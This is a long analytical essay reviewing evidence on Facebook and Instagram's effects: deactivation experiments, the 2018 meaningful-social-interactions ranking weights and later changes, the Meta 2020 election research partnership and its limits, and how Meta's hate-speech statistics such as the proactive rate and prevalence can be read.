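Early academic experiments on quitting Facebook were mostly too small or too loosely run to support firm conclusions. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues listed them in an appendix to the four-week study just mentioned. In one experiment, 1,765 people began but 151 were randomised and completed the final survey. Some studies excluded participants who had not followed instructions, which undoes much of the benefit of random assignment, because people who manage to stay off Facebook may differ from people who don't. In another study, 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 12% of the group that quit Facebook.

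Their own experiment, in 2018, was a big improvement. They recruited American users through Facebook ads, paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and checked the participants' public profile pages to make sure they had. The main analysis covered 1,637 people, and more than 98% of participants completed the final survey. Deactivating improved an overall index of well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

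A much larger study came out of the company's partnership with academics on the 2020 election. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report two experiments, one on each app. The treatment groups stopped using the app for the six weeks before the election, while the control groups stopped for only the first of those weeks. At the end, people who had left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations.

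The company made this scale possible by placing invitations at the top of users' feeds between 31 August and 12 September. According to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025), 10.6 million Facebook users received an invitation, about 673,000 clicked on it, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis, or about one in 530 of those invited. On Instagram, 2.6 million invitations produced 15,585 participants, or about one in 170. All participants had said they were willing to give up the app, and people who are unwilling may be affected differently.

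Facebook abandoned its own study of quitting, which it had planned to run for a month, but helped academics run a longer one that covered both apps. Recruitment for the academic study began at almost the same time as Facebook's researchers were presenting the Mercury pilot. The results on users' emotions did not appear until April 2025.

After a viral post on X called these results shocking, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that eight of the study's 27 authors worked for Meta and concluded that the study had found little evidence of harm. An improvement of 0.04 or 0.06 standard deviations moves the median person up by about two percentiles, which seems closer to Reason's description. In exploratory analyses, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The Instagram result matches the concern in the leaked surveys, though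 researchers who check enough subgroups will usually find one with a larger effect by chance.

The design may also understate the benefit of quitting. The control groups also took a week off, so the study compared six weeks off Facebook with one and would miss any lasting benefit of the first week. Other features could bias the estimate in either direction. Northeastern Global News reports that more people dropped out of some groups than others, the outcomes were self-reported, and the results may not apply outside an election season. Political news makes many people miserable, so leaving Facebook in October 2020 may have helped more than leaving it in a quiet month would.

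Reviews that combine many experiments disagree. According to After Babel, a 2025 meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues found an average improvement of about 0.22 standard deviations when people cut back on social media for a sustained period. A 2024 meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average of about 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ferguson pooled a wider mix of experiments, which could explain part of the gap. Haidt and Rausch argue that combining different uses and outcomes in this way hides larger effects.

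The effect of 0.22 is still about four times the size of those in the election study, which had more participants than most meta-analyses. Small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect, which raises the average in any review that includes them. For adults who quit one app for a few weeks, the true effect on mood is probably closer to 0.05 than to 0.2.

After Babel argues that 0.22 matters by comparing it with the effect of childhood maltreatment on depression and anxiety, which one review puts at 0.22 to 0.25. But the maltreatment figure measures the risk of illness years later, while the trials measure how people say they feel after a few weeks away from an app. Any improvement in the trials could last, but a short trial cannot establish whether it does. If it is temporary, it could matter much less than the effect of maltreatment, even though the numbers are similar.

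Another limitation of trials of individuals is that someone who quits Instagram alone misses out on what their friends are still doing there. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study in which American college students wanted an average of $47 to give up Instagram for a month and $59 to give up TikTok. On average, they would have paid to have most students on campus, themselves included, give up the apps. An experiment in which one person quits and their friends stay tests the option students found less attractive. The effect of a whole school leaving could be larger, and a platform could not measure it from log data unless a whole school left.

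### People who know they have quit

Experiments on leaving Facebook cannot use a placebo, so participants know that they have quit. They can usually guess what the researchers are looking for, and many have heard that social media is bad for them. Jean Twenge's much-discussed article in *The Atlantic*, "Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?", had appeared in 2017. Some participants may feel better because they expect to, while others may feel the same but report feeling better because that seems to be the right answer.

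A few such people could account for the results. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, the average would improve by 0.05 standard deviations if one participant in 20 moved their answer up by a single point just because they had quit. That is about as large as the effects in the election study. Expectation is a less convincing explanation for an effect of 0.2, which would require one person in five to do the same.

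The subgroup results are a weak test of whether expectations explain the whole improvement, because they are exploratory and too uncertain to support much of an argument either way. If expectations did explain all of it, the improvement should be largest among the people who most expect it. Women under 25 may well have heard more warnings about Instagram than anyone else, which would fit, but it is harder to see why people over 35 would have the strongest beliefs about Facebook.

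This objection applies to every deactivation study, whether a company or a university runs it. Participants in Mercury, the 2018 study and the election study all knew they had quit. Stone accepted this when he said that the pilot had found the same effect as public research. Meta therefore cannot use expectation effects to dismiss Mercury and then cite the small improvements in outside trials as reliable evidence that its apps do little harm. Critics have the same problem when they present Mercury as confirmation of the academic trials, as After Babel does, because if both have the same bias, their agreement is weaker evidence about Facebook than it seems.

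Unlike outside researchers, the company could avoid this problem by running an A/B test, which changed what people saw without asking them to do anything or telling them what to expect. Most would not know they were in an experiment. Daisy came fairly close to this. Instagram had announced that it was testing hidden like counts, so some participants probably guessed why theirs had disappeared, but one of them told researchers that few people would notice. The fall in negative comparison is small and uncertain, but expectation effects are a less serious problem for it than for Mercury.

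Researchers can use phone records to check whether people who quit spend the extra time on other apps or use their phones less at night, and expecting to sleep better does not by itself change when people use their phones. These records cannot measure whether someone feels less lonely. Haidt and Rausch also rely on natural experiments, in which people gain or lose access to social media for reasons unrelated to any study. These people have not volunteered to quit, so they have less reason to expect an improvement, but researchers have to rule out other differences between the places or periods they compare.

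### What publishing the pilot would have added

By September 2020 academics already had a randomised trial, run in 2018, in which people felt slightly better after four weeks without Facebook. A one-week pilot that also found an improvement would not have changed their estimates much. Suppose the pilot had 400 participants and found an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. The 2018 trial had about four times as many people, so weighting the two results by precision would have raised the estimate from 0.09 to about 0.12. The election study would then have lowered it again.

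Publishing the pilot would have made more difference to people deciding how far to trust the company. According to After Babel, Zuckerberg accepted at a 2024 Senate hearing that social media use correlates with poor mental health, but added that "there's a difference between correlation and causation". That is correct, and a fair criticism of many surveys. Senators did not know that Facebook had run its own randomised test, or that at least one employee thought it showed a causal effect. If Facebook had published the pilot along with its doubts about expectation effects, outside researchers could have checked whether those doubts were justified.

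The study Facebook never completed would have been more valuable than the result it kept to itself. By studying people during a month without both apps, using log data and phone records, Facebook could have produced a large experimental result on Instagram by 2021, about four years before the election study did. The experiment might have shown who benefited from leaving and what they did with the time. It is less clear whether it would have settled anything about teenagers. The passages the lawyers quote from the design do not mention an age group, and the election study recruited only adults.

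## Studies of how the feed ranks posts

Many of the leaked documents concern tests in which Facebook changed the order of posts in some users' news feeds. They suggest that modest changes could reduce the amount of false or inflammatory material people saw. In 2020 outside academics ran their own experiments on the feed, with the company's help, and found no effect on people's political attitudes.

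### How a post gets its score

Someone who opens Facebook usually has far more posts waiting than they will read. The ranking system scores every post for that user and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, explain that it calculates new scores each time the user refreshes the feed, and that it can draw on more than 10,000 signals, including the strength of the internet connection. It uses these signals to estimate how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, commenting on or resharing the post. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.

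The weights reflect what the company wants users to do. In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt them around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said in public that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that also give a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

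The company built the first version in just over a month. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used past experiments to estimate how much more people posted after receiving extra likes or comments. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared.

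In the final scale, a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth five, as was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning one with a photo or at least about five words, was worth 30. Published accounts disagree on some other values. Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP to an event, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

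Suppose a user's feed has two posts to rank, both from friends. One is a photo of a new puppy. The system predicts a 20% chance that she will like it, a 4% chance that she will click "love" and a 1% chance that she will write a significant comment. The other is a news story about a politician she can't stand, with a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of an "angry" reaction and a 1.5% chance of a significant comment. At the 2018 weights, the photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.70, and the story scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.015 × 30 = 0.80. The feed shows her the story first, although she is four times as likely to like the photo.

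Facebook later lowered the weights for reactions in several steps. The table shows the scores of the same two posts under each set of weights, with comments kept at 30 points.

| Reaction weights | Puppy photo | News story |
|---|---|---|
| Love 5, angry 5 (from 2017) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Love 4, angry 4 (2018) | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Love 1.5, angry 1.5 (2020) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Love 2, angry 0 (from September 2020) | 0.58 | 0.50 |

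The photo moves to the top only at the last step. If the chance of a comment on the story were 2% instead of 1.5%, the story would still score 0.65 at that step and stay in first place. Removing the points for anger therefore does little to demote a post that also starts arguments in the comments.

Real scores had many more factors and a different scale. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. This undermined one of Facebook's main safeguards, cutting a suspect post's score in half, because a post with half a billion points would still be at the top of the feed. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

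### Early signs of trouble

The MSI change did roughly what the business needed. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell according to the memos Hagey and Horwitz saw, but rose according to a November 2019 note that Metz quotes.

Publishers noticed the change quickly. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and by 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive things his company published were the ones that spread. He had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's staff found something similar. They reported in a November 2018 memo that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

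In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain made similar complaints. The parties were explaining their own behaviour, so they had a motive to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm, Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could account for the rise.

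Outsiders knew much of this before the leak. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. Anyone could count the reactions on a public post, but outsiders could not see how the feed weighted them. In 2017 the company misled outsiders by telling the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much.

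Before the press covered the leaked documents, Facebook prepared a defence in an internal memo, arguing that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. The claim in the leaked ranking memos is narrower, that the feed rewarded hostile posts and that publishers and parties responded by writing more of them.

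### What Facebook tested, adopted and refused

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news than on other political and health content. Staff proposed that year to make "angry" count less in ranking than the other reactions. The company rejected the idea at the last minute because it did not want to judge some emotions as better than others. It cut all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020 and set "angry" to zero that September.

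After that change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all, but they do not say how large these reductions were. Facebook also changed other weights in the same overhaul, including those for "love" and for one-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may explain only part of the reductions.

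Reason objected that "love" had received the same extra weight and that people used it about 25 times as often, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million for "angry". At five points each, angry reactions supplied less than 2% of all the points from likes, loves and angers. So the formula did not fill the average feed with rage. But the system ranks posts against one another, and the reactions to a political story may be mostly angry. A five-point weight could move such a story to the top of the feed from somewhere the user never scrolls to.

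The other main target was the reshare. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, 2024) describes the spread of a post as a tree, with the original at the root and a new link for every reshare. A deep tree contains a long chain of people resharing what others have reshared. Facebook's formula gave extra points to posts that it predicted would spread this way, through a component known as "downstream MSI". In early tests, reducing that component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

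Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to everything else. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was willing to test it, but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had already made changes of this kind in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

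This refusal is hard to judge because the news accounts do not say how much the wider change would have reduced engagement or how much false content it would have removed. The memo does show the standard Zuckerberg applied, which outsiders could only have guessed at.

A leaked memo, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, shows how the company planned such a test. The experiment would cover 4% of users for a month in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three groups of 1% would each get a different limit on reshares, and the remaining 1% would keep the normal feed. The first limit slowed posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares, the second demoted posts at least two reshares from the original, and the third removed downstream MSI for all content. The authors preferred limits that applied to every post because the software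 that identified political content missed a lot of it in these countries. They also thought such limits would be easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

The memo is a plan, so it contains no results. In the comments, a colleague pointed out that the evidence linking long reshare chains to misinformation came only from the United States. Another employee answered that Facebook had already demoted such posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and that this had reduced inflammatory content.

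Facebook's researchers also created test accounts to see what the platform would recommend. In 2019 one of them set up an account for a fictional conservative mother from North Carolina, Carol Smith, and used it to follow a few mainstream pages such as Fox News. Within days, Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory that powerful people secretly run a child abuse ring. Another researcher opened an account in India and accepted whatever Facebook recommended. After three weeks the account's feed was full of hate speech, misinformation and graphic images.

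A test account shows what the system can do to one user, but not how many real people have the same experience. Few people accept every recommendation. Facebook could have used its logs to count the users who went from ordinary conservative pages to QAnon groups, but outsiders could not. Outsiders can run tests, although platforms usually forbid fake accounts. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* describes a British study in which researchers set up new TikTok accounts and saw the level of misogynistic videos rise fourfold in five days.

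### The 2020 election studies

In early 2020, Facebook began a partnership with academics to study that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. Besides the deactivation study, the project included several experiments that changed participants' feeds.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the methods. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to answer surveys and share their data. Participants who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The feed experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

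Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which put the newest posts first. They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. This agrees with the statement in a leaked 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", that use "immediately drops" wherever the company turns ranking off (quoted in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*).

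Facebook's chronological feed contained about half as much uncivil content as its ranked feed, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Posts from politically like-minded sources made up 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the ranked feed, and posts from the other side made up 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. After three months, users of the two feeds did not differ detectably in how much they disliked the opposing party, how extreme their views were, what they knew about the campaign or whether they said they had voted.

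In a second experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen minority. These people saw less political news than the control group, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about recent events, although that result was not statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole. Polarisation did not change. A third experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

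The project was still producing papers in 2026. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes an experiment led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin. For half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, the researchers removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly found to be spreading falsehoods. Exposure to such sources in the targeted feeds fell by about 70%, but none of the ten measured outcomes changed, including belief in false claims.

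The 70% figure makes the treatment sound stronger than it was. Facebook users saw about 250 posts a day, and the researchers removed about three. The same paper reports that untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median user saw. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, however, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups. The estimates for heavy consumers are less precise, so the experiment is least informative about the people for whom removal would matter most. The researchers also counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so they left out any sources the fact-checkers missed.

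### Independence by permission

The academics had negotiated considerable protection. They took no money from the company, had the final say on study design and interpretation, and refused to deal with its public relations staff. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's official rapporteur, sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and judged the research rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

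Wagner disagreed with that description. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it should not be a model for future work. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he explained that Meta paid for the studies and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, so company staff ran the analyses while the academics checked the code. The academics could choose among existing options, such as a chronological feed, but the company would not let them design new kinds of feed.

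The leaked documents describe fixes that Facebook's staff considered promising, such as removing downstream MSI from all posts. None of the three feed experiments published in 2023 tested that fix alone.

The academics also depended on the company to tell them what research was possible. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that it could not have them. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

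Meta's staff recommended finishing the feed experiments first and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, so there was an innocent reason for the order. Still, the first headlines reported that Facebook was not to blame. Nick Clegg issued a similar statement, which Wagner thought went beyond what the papers showed.

### The emergency measures

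In 2024, Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues, whose work University College Dublin summarised, began a more technical dispute about the feed experiments. They pointed out that Facebook had made 63 emergency changes to the feed from around the start of November 2020, which it called "break glass" measures, to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. They estimated that these changes cut the share of untrustworthy news in what ordinary users saw by about 24%. The experiments were running at the time, so for more than half of their three months, the "normal" feed used for comparison contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

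Random assignment still worked, so the experiment remains a fair test of the chronological feed against the ranked feed Facebook was running that autumn, but it is a worse guide to the ranked feed in an ordinary month. Guess and colleagues found over two-thirds more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed. If the emergency measures had reduced such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the chronological feed would have contained about 27% more of it than a normal ranked feed. The measures covered only part of the period, so the real correction is smaller. A normal ranked feed would still contain less untrustworthy content than a chronological one, but the difference would be smaller than the paper implies.

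The effect on the attitude results is harder to work out. A ranked feed with more untrustworthy news might have produced a detectable difference, though experiments that changed exposure by much more than 24% did not find one. The dispute is also about disclosure. Two of the project's academics, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, responded to the critics in print. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics answered that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the measures. This is the stronger part of their case, because readers of a paper about "the algorithm" needed to know that the company had changed it halfway through.

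### Experiments without the company

Researchers have since found ways to experiment on feeds without the platforms' permission, mostly on X, formerly Twitter. In one method, participants install a browser extension on their computers that intercepts the posts the site sends and can record or rearrange them before they appear on the screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to experiments of this kind. These experiments miss most of what people see in phone apps, and participants have to trust the researchers with their feeds.

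In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to compare what Twitter's algorithm showed 806 users with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. The researchers reached these findings without internal documents, and the results are close to what Facebook's staff had suspected about their own formula.

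During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of reordering people's feeds on X. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and a browser extension to move those posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small but happened within days, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

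The largest independent experiment was published in 2026. In 2023, Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either its ranked or its chronological feed for seven weeks, using the setting that lets users choose between them. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move towards less conservative positions. Neither group's feelings about the opposing party changed much.

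PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports the researchers' explanation that early exposure to the algorithm has a lasting effect on what users do. People on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. When they turned the ranking off, they still followed those accounts, so they kept seeing their posts.

Facebook remains harder to study. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), the researchers had to use the number of reactions to a news outlet's posts as a substitute for the number of people who saw them. They checked that the two were correlated, but a change in the ranking can also alter who sees a post and how they react, which makes the substitute less reliable.

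### Why the leaked tests and the published experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. Facebook's internal tests mostly counted what appeared in the feed, such as the amount of misinformation people saw, while the main results of the election studies concern what people believed and felt. When the academics looked at the feed, they also found that ranking and reshares had large effects on its contents. A person can see fewer false stories for three months and still dislike the other party just as much, because their opinion of it comes from years of television, family and friends.

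Facebook's staff and the academics also tested different changes to the feed. The staff removed only one part of the ranking formula, while the academics replaced the whole formula with a chronological feed, which changed many things at once. The chronological feed had less incivility but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts and did find an effect on feelings. The chronological feed's failure therefore may not mean that other changes to the ranking would fail.

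The X experiment suggests another reason to be careful about the 2020 results. Almost everyone in the Facebook studies had used a ranked feed for years, so the academics could test only the effect of removing it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm which builds up over years is unlikely to reverse in a few weeks. It also points out that the election project used stricter statistical thresholds than Meta's researchers had used when reporting benefits. Stricter thresholds are good practice when a study has many outcomes, but they make it easier to miss a real effect.

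Three months is not especially short by comparison, since Facebook planned to run its big reshare test for one month. A month is long enough to count misinformation in the feed, but much too short for someone's politics to change.

The most serious limitation of all these experiments, including Facebook's own, is that they change the feed for some users while publishers and politicians go on writing for everyone else. If the Polish party did make 80% of its posts negative because of the 2018 ranking, those posts reached both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups cannot reveal that effect, however large the sample. The parties' complaints are weak evidence, but they concern a kind of harm that the election studies could not have detected.

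To measure how ranking affects publishers, a researcher would have to change the ranking for a whole country and watch what publishers did. Facebook made some changes of this kind. By September 2018, according to Metz, it was using a different mix of meaningful social interactions (MSI) and video in 11 countries, and it later limited reshares in a few others. These were not randomised experiments, and the company often chose countries because they were already in trouble. But with the dates and the list of countries, outside researchers could have used public pages alone to compare political posts before and after each change.

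## Figures and datasets the company gave out

Facebook also released information about itself voluntarily. It published quarterly reports on how it enforced its rules, and in August 2021 it began listing the most widely seen content in the United States. It also gave academics in the Social Science One partnership a very large dataset on the links people shared. Most of the published figures seem to have been correct by the company's own definitions, but they were easy to misinterpret. The dataset was wrong because it left out about half of Facebook's American users.

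### Two figures for hate speech

In October 2021 Facebook's vice president of integrity responded to press coverage of the leak in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). Rosen wrote that Facebook found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. This share, called the proactive rate, was 23.6% in late 2017, according to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020).

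Facebook's staff had been much less positive in March 2021, estimating that the posts its software took down accounted for only 3% to 5% of all hate speech views, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints part of a *Journal* article. For violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6%. In mid-2019 a senior engineer had estimated 2% for hate speech, and doubted that Facebook could get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy.

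Both figures can be true. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, and each gets the same number of views. Automated systems remove 40 of them, or 4%. Users report some of the others, and moderators remove one. Facebook has taken down 41 posts and left 959 up. It found 40 of the 41 itself, so its proactive rate is 40 ÷ 41, or 97.6%.

The proactive rate can rise while enforcement gets worse. If moderators had more time for complaints and removed ten reported posts instead of one, Facebook would take down 50 posts and its proactive rate would fall to 80%. Cutting the moderators' time would bring the rate back up to 97.6% and leave nine more hateful posts online. The leaked documents describe Facebook doing something similar in 2019, when it reduced the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that lowered the number of complaints. Fox Business reports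 that this made the technology look more successful than it was in the company's public statistics.

Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies' policies, compared an earlier public figure of 95% with the leaked estimate. It concluded that the two were "not technically contradictory" but typical of how Facebook left things out of its public statements. When Haugen gave evidence to the UK Parliament, her questioner wrongly described the 97% as the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removed. Critics often shortened the leaked estimate to "3 to 5% of hate speech", although it covered only automated removals and measured views rather than posts. If the software mostly caught posts that few people saw, it could have removed a larger share of posts than of views.

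Rosen accepted that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but he had a reasonable explanation for the low rate of removal. Facebook estimated that about 5 in every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Suppose a program checked 10,000 posts, 5 of them hateful, and caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would remove about 100 innocent posts, including some by people describing or condemning abuse they had received. Facebook therefore set a high threshold for automatic removal and showed many doubtful posts to fewer people instead. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* reports that Facebook spokesman Andy Stone made the same point about the leaked percentages. Showing a post to fewer people reduces the harm, but Fox Business notes that the accounts behind such posts went unpunished.

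Outsiders could see from its definition that the proactive rate ignored posts Facebook missed, but estimating their number was much harder. An outside team could in principle have recruited a panel of users, labelled everything they saw and checked which hateful posts later disappeared. But at 5 hateful views in 10,000, it would have had to examine a million views to find 500 hateful ones.

### Views and people

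Rosen wanted the public to judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of all content views that contain rule-breaking material. The prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05% in October 2021, down by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because it includes what the company missed and falls when Facebook shows a hateful post to fewer people. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor EY gave its opinion that the enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated by the specified criteria. This opinion supports the calculation, but prevalence may still be the wrong measure for a reader's question.

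BEEF, Instagram's survey of bad experiences in the past week, counted people instead of views, and 51% of users reported at least one. Suppose 1,000 people each see 250 posts a day, about the number that Facebook users saw in one of the 2020 election studies. Together they see 1.75 million posts in a week. If 510 of them each have one bad experience from a single post, those 510 views are about 0.03% of the total. The company could accurately report that percentage even though half its users had a bad experience that week. The real gap is wider because prevalence leaves out upsetting material that the rules allow.

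Facebook's older survey, TRIPS, allows a closer comparison because it asked about hate speech. Social Media Today reports that 33 US states, in a later lawsuit, contrasted the survey's results with Meta's public figure of 10 or 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 content views. In TRIPS, 17.6% of Facebook users and 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The states argue that Meta's reports misrepresented how common such encounters were.

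But the survey does not show that the prevalence figure was too low. At 10.5 hateful views per 10,000, someone who sees 250 posts a day, or 1,750 a week, will see an average of 1.8 hateful posts a week. If chance alone decided who saw them, the share of people seeing at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00105)^1750, or about 84%, far more than the 17.6% who reported hate speech in the survey. Some people probably scroll past hate speech without noticing or remembering it, and many see fewer than 250 posts a day. Hate speech is also likely to be concentrated in some people's feeds. If the survey question covered about a week and only those who reported hate speech had seen any, they would have seen an average of about ten hateful posts each. Prevalence could be 0.1% whether hate speech was spread across nearly all feeds or concentrated in a few.

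| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Figure for hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Removed content that Facebook found first | All hate speech removed | Over 97% (October 2021) |
| Internal estimate | Views of posts that automated systems removed | All views of hate speech | 3–5% (March 2021) |
| Prevalence | Views of hate speech | All content views | 0.05% (October 2021) |
| TRIPS | People who said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination | People surveyed | 17.6% on Facebook |

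A regulator that wants to know whether a company enforces its own rules needs a figure given as a share of all rule-breaking content, as in the internal estimate. For a regulator responsible for users' safety, the share of users affected matters more. It would need that share for a given week, by age group, and a measure of how much the worst-affected users see. It would also want the total number of views, because a small percentage can still be a large number. If 100 million people each saw 250 posts a day, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean 12.5 million views of hate speech daily.

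An outside pollster could have produced the per-person figure without Facebook's help. Prevalence is harder to check because doing so requires a representative sample of what everyone saw.

Prevalence is most useful for following a trend, provided the company keeps measuring it the same way. Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026, and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. These tools may well be more accurate, but if they miss the same kinds of hate speech as the AI systems that enforce the rules do, those posts will stay up and also be absent from the prevalence figure. Meta could make the change easier to judge by publishing figures from both methods for at least one period.

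### Cross-check

A platform-wide average could not show that Facebook treated some users differently. The company usually took down an ordinary user's post as soon as it identified the post as breaking the rules. Under its cross-check programme, posts by people on certain lists stayed up until someone reviewed them again. The *Journal* reported from the leaked documents that the programme had grown to at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Outsiders had known that such a programme existed, but not how big it was, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*.

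Some of Facebook's staff had objected long before the leak. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the *Journal*'s account of a confidential internal review from 2019, in which staff called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

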